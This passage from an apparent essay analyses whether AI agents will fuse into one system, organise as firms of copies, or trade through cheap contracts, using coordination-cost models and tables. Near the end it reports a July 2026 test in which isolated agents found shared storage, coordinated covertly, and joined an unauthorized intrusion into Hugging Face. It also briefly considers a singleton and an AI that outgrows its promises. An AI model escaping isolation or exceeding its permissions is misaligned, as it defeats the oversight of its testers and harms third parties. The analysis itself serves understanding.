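This is a good argument against one *design* taking over everything, but a weaker one against one *goal* doing so. A single owner could train different copies for different niches and vary their behavior so that rivals can't exploit them all. Plankton species that limit each other's numbers also can't agree to combine, whereas two AIs in the same position might. And if a singleton did form, it would have no competitors left to limit it.

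Some researchers expect AI to remain many separate systems for broader reasons. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) says the picture of a single giant mind is almost certainly wrong, and that intelligence will develop socially if it follows the path of earlier evolutionary transitions. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) says AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. But the analogy with evolutionary transitions fits consolidation at least as well, since the bacteria that became mitochondria did not remain independent.

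Distance might preserve variety more reliably. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so an agent that spread that far would have to let its distant parts decide for themselves, and their goals could drift apart. The agent could grow only as far as it could keep its successors loyal.

### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use. If he was right, AI agents that lower that cost should make firms smaller. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. Agents could also make it easier to learn what people want, verify who they are and enforce their agreements, which would allow kinds of markets that are impractical today.

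Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, including congestion. If 1,000 buyers each ask five sellers for a quote, the sellers receive 5,000 requests. If each buyer's agent asks all 1,000 sellers because asking is free, the sellers receive a million, and someone has to pay for the answers. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare once they know that software is doing the comparing. They leave the net effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question.

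Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, go further and predict a "Great Unbundling" in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They expect customers to tell an AI interface what they want, the request to pass through a thin layer of shared standards, and many small specialized agents to compete to do the work. They disclose that they both founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

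The model adds up the costs of connecting suppliers, checking their work and governing the system. If each of 20 suppliers needs a separate connection to every other, there are 190 connections to maintain, and a 21st supplier adds 20 more. With a shared standard, each supplier connects once, so there are 20 connections, and a 21st supplier adds one.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for fusing. The ten AIs that watched each other in 45 pairs could save as much by connecting to a common inspection system, which would need only ten links, provided they all trusted it.

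Checking is the harder part. In the model, the cost of checking a task that involves *k* suppliers is

*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*².

The first term covers checks that work on one supplier at a time. If suppliers can reuse the same tests, γ is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term covers checks that different suppliers' work fits together, and *q* is the share of suppliers for whom this matters. Suppose *b* and *d* are 1 and γ is ½. With *q* = 0.05, checking costs 2.8 for four suppliers and about 7 for nine. With *q* = 0.5, it costs 10 for four and 43.5 for nine.

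Small firms should therefore do well in work like research, where a customer can check and replace each piece separately. They should do badly in work like settling payments, where every record has to agree with every other. Klein and Wieczorek accept that such work may move back into large organizations.

Their second reason for small firms is that when rules and tools change often, keeping up is expensive, and a specialist can spread the cost over many clients. If an update costs 100, a specialist with 50 clients can recover it by charging each client 2. But this advantage could fade if learning the new rules takes a general AI little more effort than finding and checking a specialist.

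The model makes two testable predictions. The work needed to add another supplier should stay about constant as the system grows, and the total cost of coordination per task should stay roughly stable. The evidence so far is weak, consisting of early reports that new tools are easy to connect, from two people with a business interest in the outcome.

Even within one industry, firms may break up in some ways and stay whole in others. *Going Headless?* (Hydari, 2026) discusses advice that firms that make software for particular industries should give up their interfaces and sell their expertise to general-purpose agents. Hydari expects almost every such firm to connect to agents, so the real decision is which parts of the business to keep in-house.

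A market of many small firms can also be more concentrated than it looks. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that the companies that supply AI models and computing may become very large while the firms that use them fragment. A thousand ten-person firms with separate owners might all rely on copies of one model. They could then all make the same mistakes, and a change to the model's goals would affect them all at once.

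### Which cost falls faster

All three predictions start from the claim that AI lowers the cost of coordination, but they differ on which cost falls most. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that lowers coordination costs within organizations, so each manager can oversee more people. Shahidi and colleagues consider costs between organizations. A firm compares the two costs when deciding whether to do work internally or contract for it, so neither cost alone is enough to predict its choice.

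Suppose two businesses can coordinate in three ways, at the yearly costs below. In every case AI at least halves every cost.

| What AI does | Contract between separate AIs | One firm run by copies | Fused AI | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI improves | 12 | 10 | 25 | Copies |
| Cuts contract costs to a quarter and halves the others | 3 | 5 | 12.5 | Contract |
| Cuts the cost of coordinating copies to a fifth and halves the others | 6 | 2 | 12.5 | Copies |
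| Cuts the cost of agreeing on and checking a joint successor to a tenth and halves the others | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | Fusion |

Knowing that AI makes coordination much cheaper is therefore not enough to predict whether firms will grow or shrink. On a smaller scale, on-board computers in trucks also favored larger or smaller firms depending on which behavior they made visible.

Whether AIs fuse or trade can also depend on the activity. AIs may trade standard goods by contract, because the goods are easy to check, while copies of one AI do research that is hard to divide and check. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks which forms of organization arise in which situations, more than whether markets or central control will win overall.

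Contracting may become easier before fusion does, because an escrow program is easier to check than a new mind. But easier contracting doesn't solve every problem that fusion solves. It won't help if one AI will soon be strong enough to ignore its promises.

The lowest-cost arrangement also isn't certain to happen. A firm of copies can grow without its rivals' permission until a government stops it, while vetoes, outsiders or overseers can block a fusion. Copies therefore have an advantage when the two arrangements have similar costs.

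### Signs to look for

| Prediction | What would support it | What is visible by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs with different goals fuse | Rival developers' AIs jointly build a successor, check its goals and give it their assets | No known case |
| Copies displace many firms | Output per copy rises as copies are added, and one firm's AI enters many unrelated industries | Output per copy still falls as teams grow |
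| Cheap contracts shrink firms | Firms buy a growing share of their work from outside agents, and adding a supplier stays cheap | Early reports from the industry, but no systematic evidence |

Imas and colleagues see little change so far in employment or market structure. Startups are leaner, organization charts are flatter, and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising.

The best available numbers concern coordination between copies. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model of Imas and colleagues, an AI team's output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. This power corresponds to the coordination score in the formula above, so the best size for an AI firm would be two to five copies. The threshold for a giant firm is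 a score of 1, and current AIs are far below it. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

They also describe an incident in which agents organized although nobody wanted them to. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the testers would grade the agents, and 700 agents took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large groups of agents can therefore act together without a manager, although these neglected their assigned tasks.

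Firm size alone is ambiguous evidence about consolidation. 新智元 reports that startups built around AI have 25% fewer staff than comparable ones. They may be buying more from outside, as the prediction about cheap contracts implies, or replacing people with copies inside the firm, as the prediction about copies implies. Comparing what the startups buy from other firms with what they produce themselves would help distinguish the two. It would also help to count AI agents as well as people, since a firm with five employees and 5,000 copies isn't small for the purposes of this theory.

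A large change can also follow a period of stable market structure. In the models with thresholds, firms stay about the same size until coordination nearly reaches the threshold, and then grow very quickly. The exponent relating a team's output to its size should give earlier warning than the number of firms. If it rose from 0.68 to 0.95 while contracts stayed as hard to enforce as they are now, that would be good evidence that copies were about to displace many firms, even if no large AI firm existed yet.
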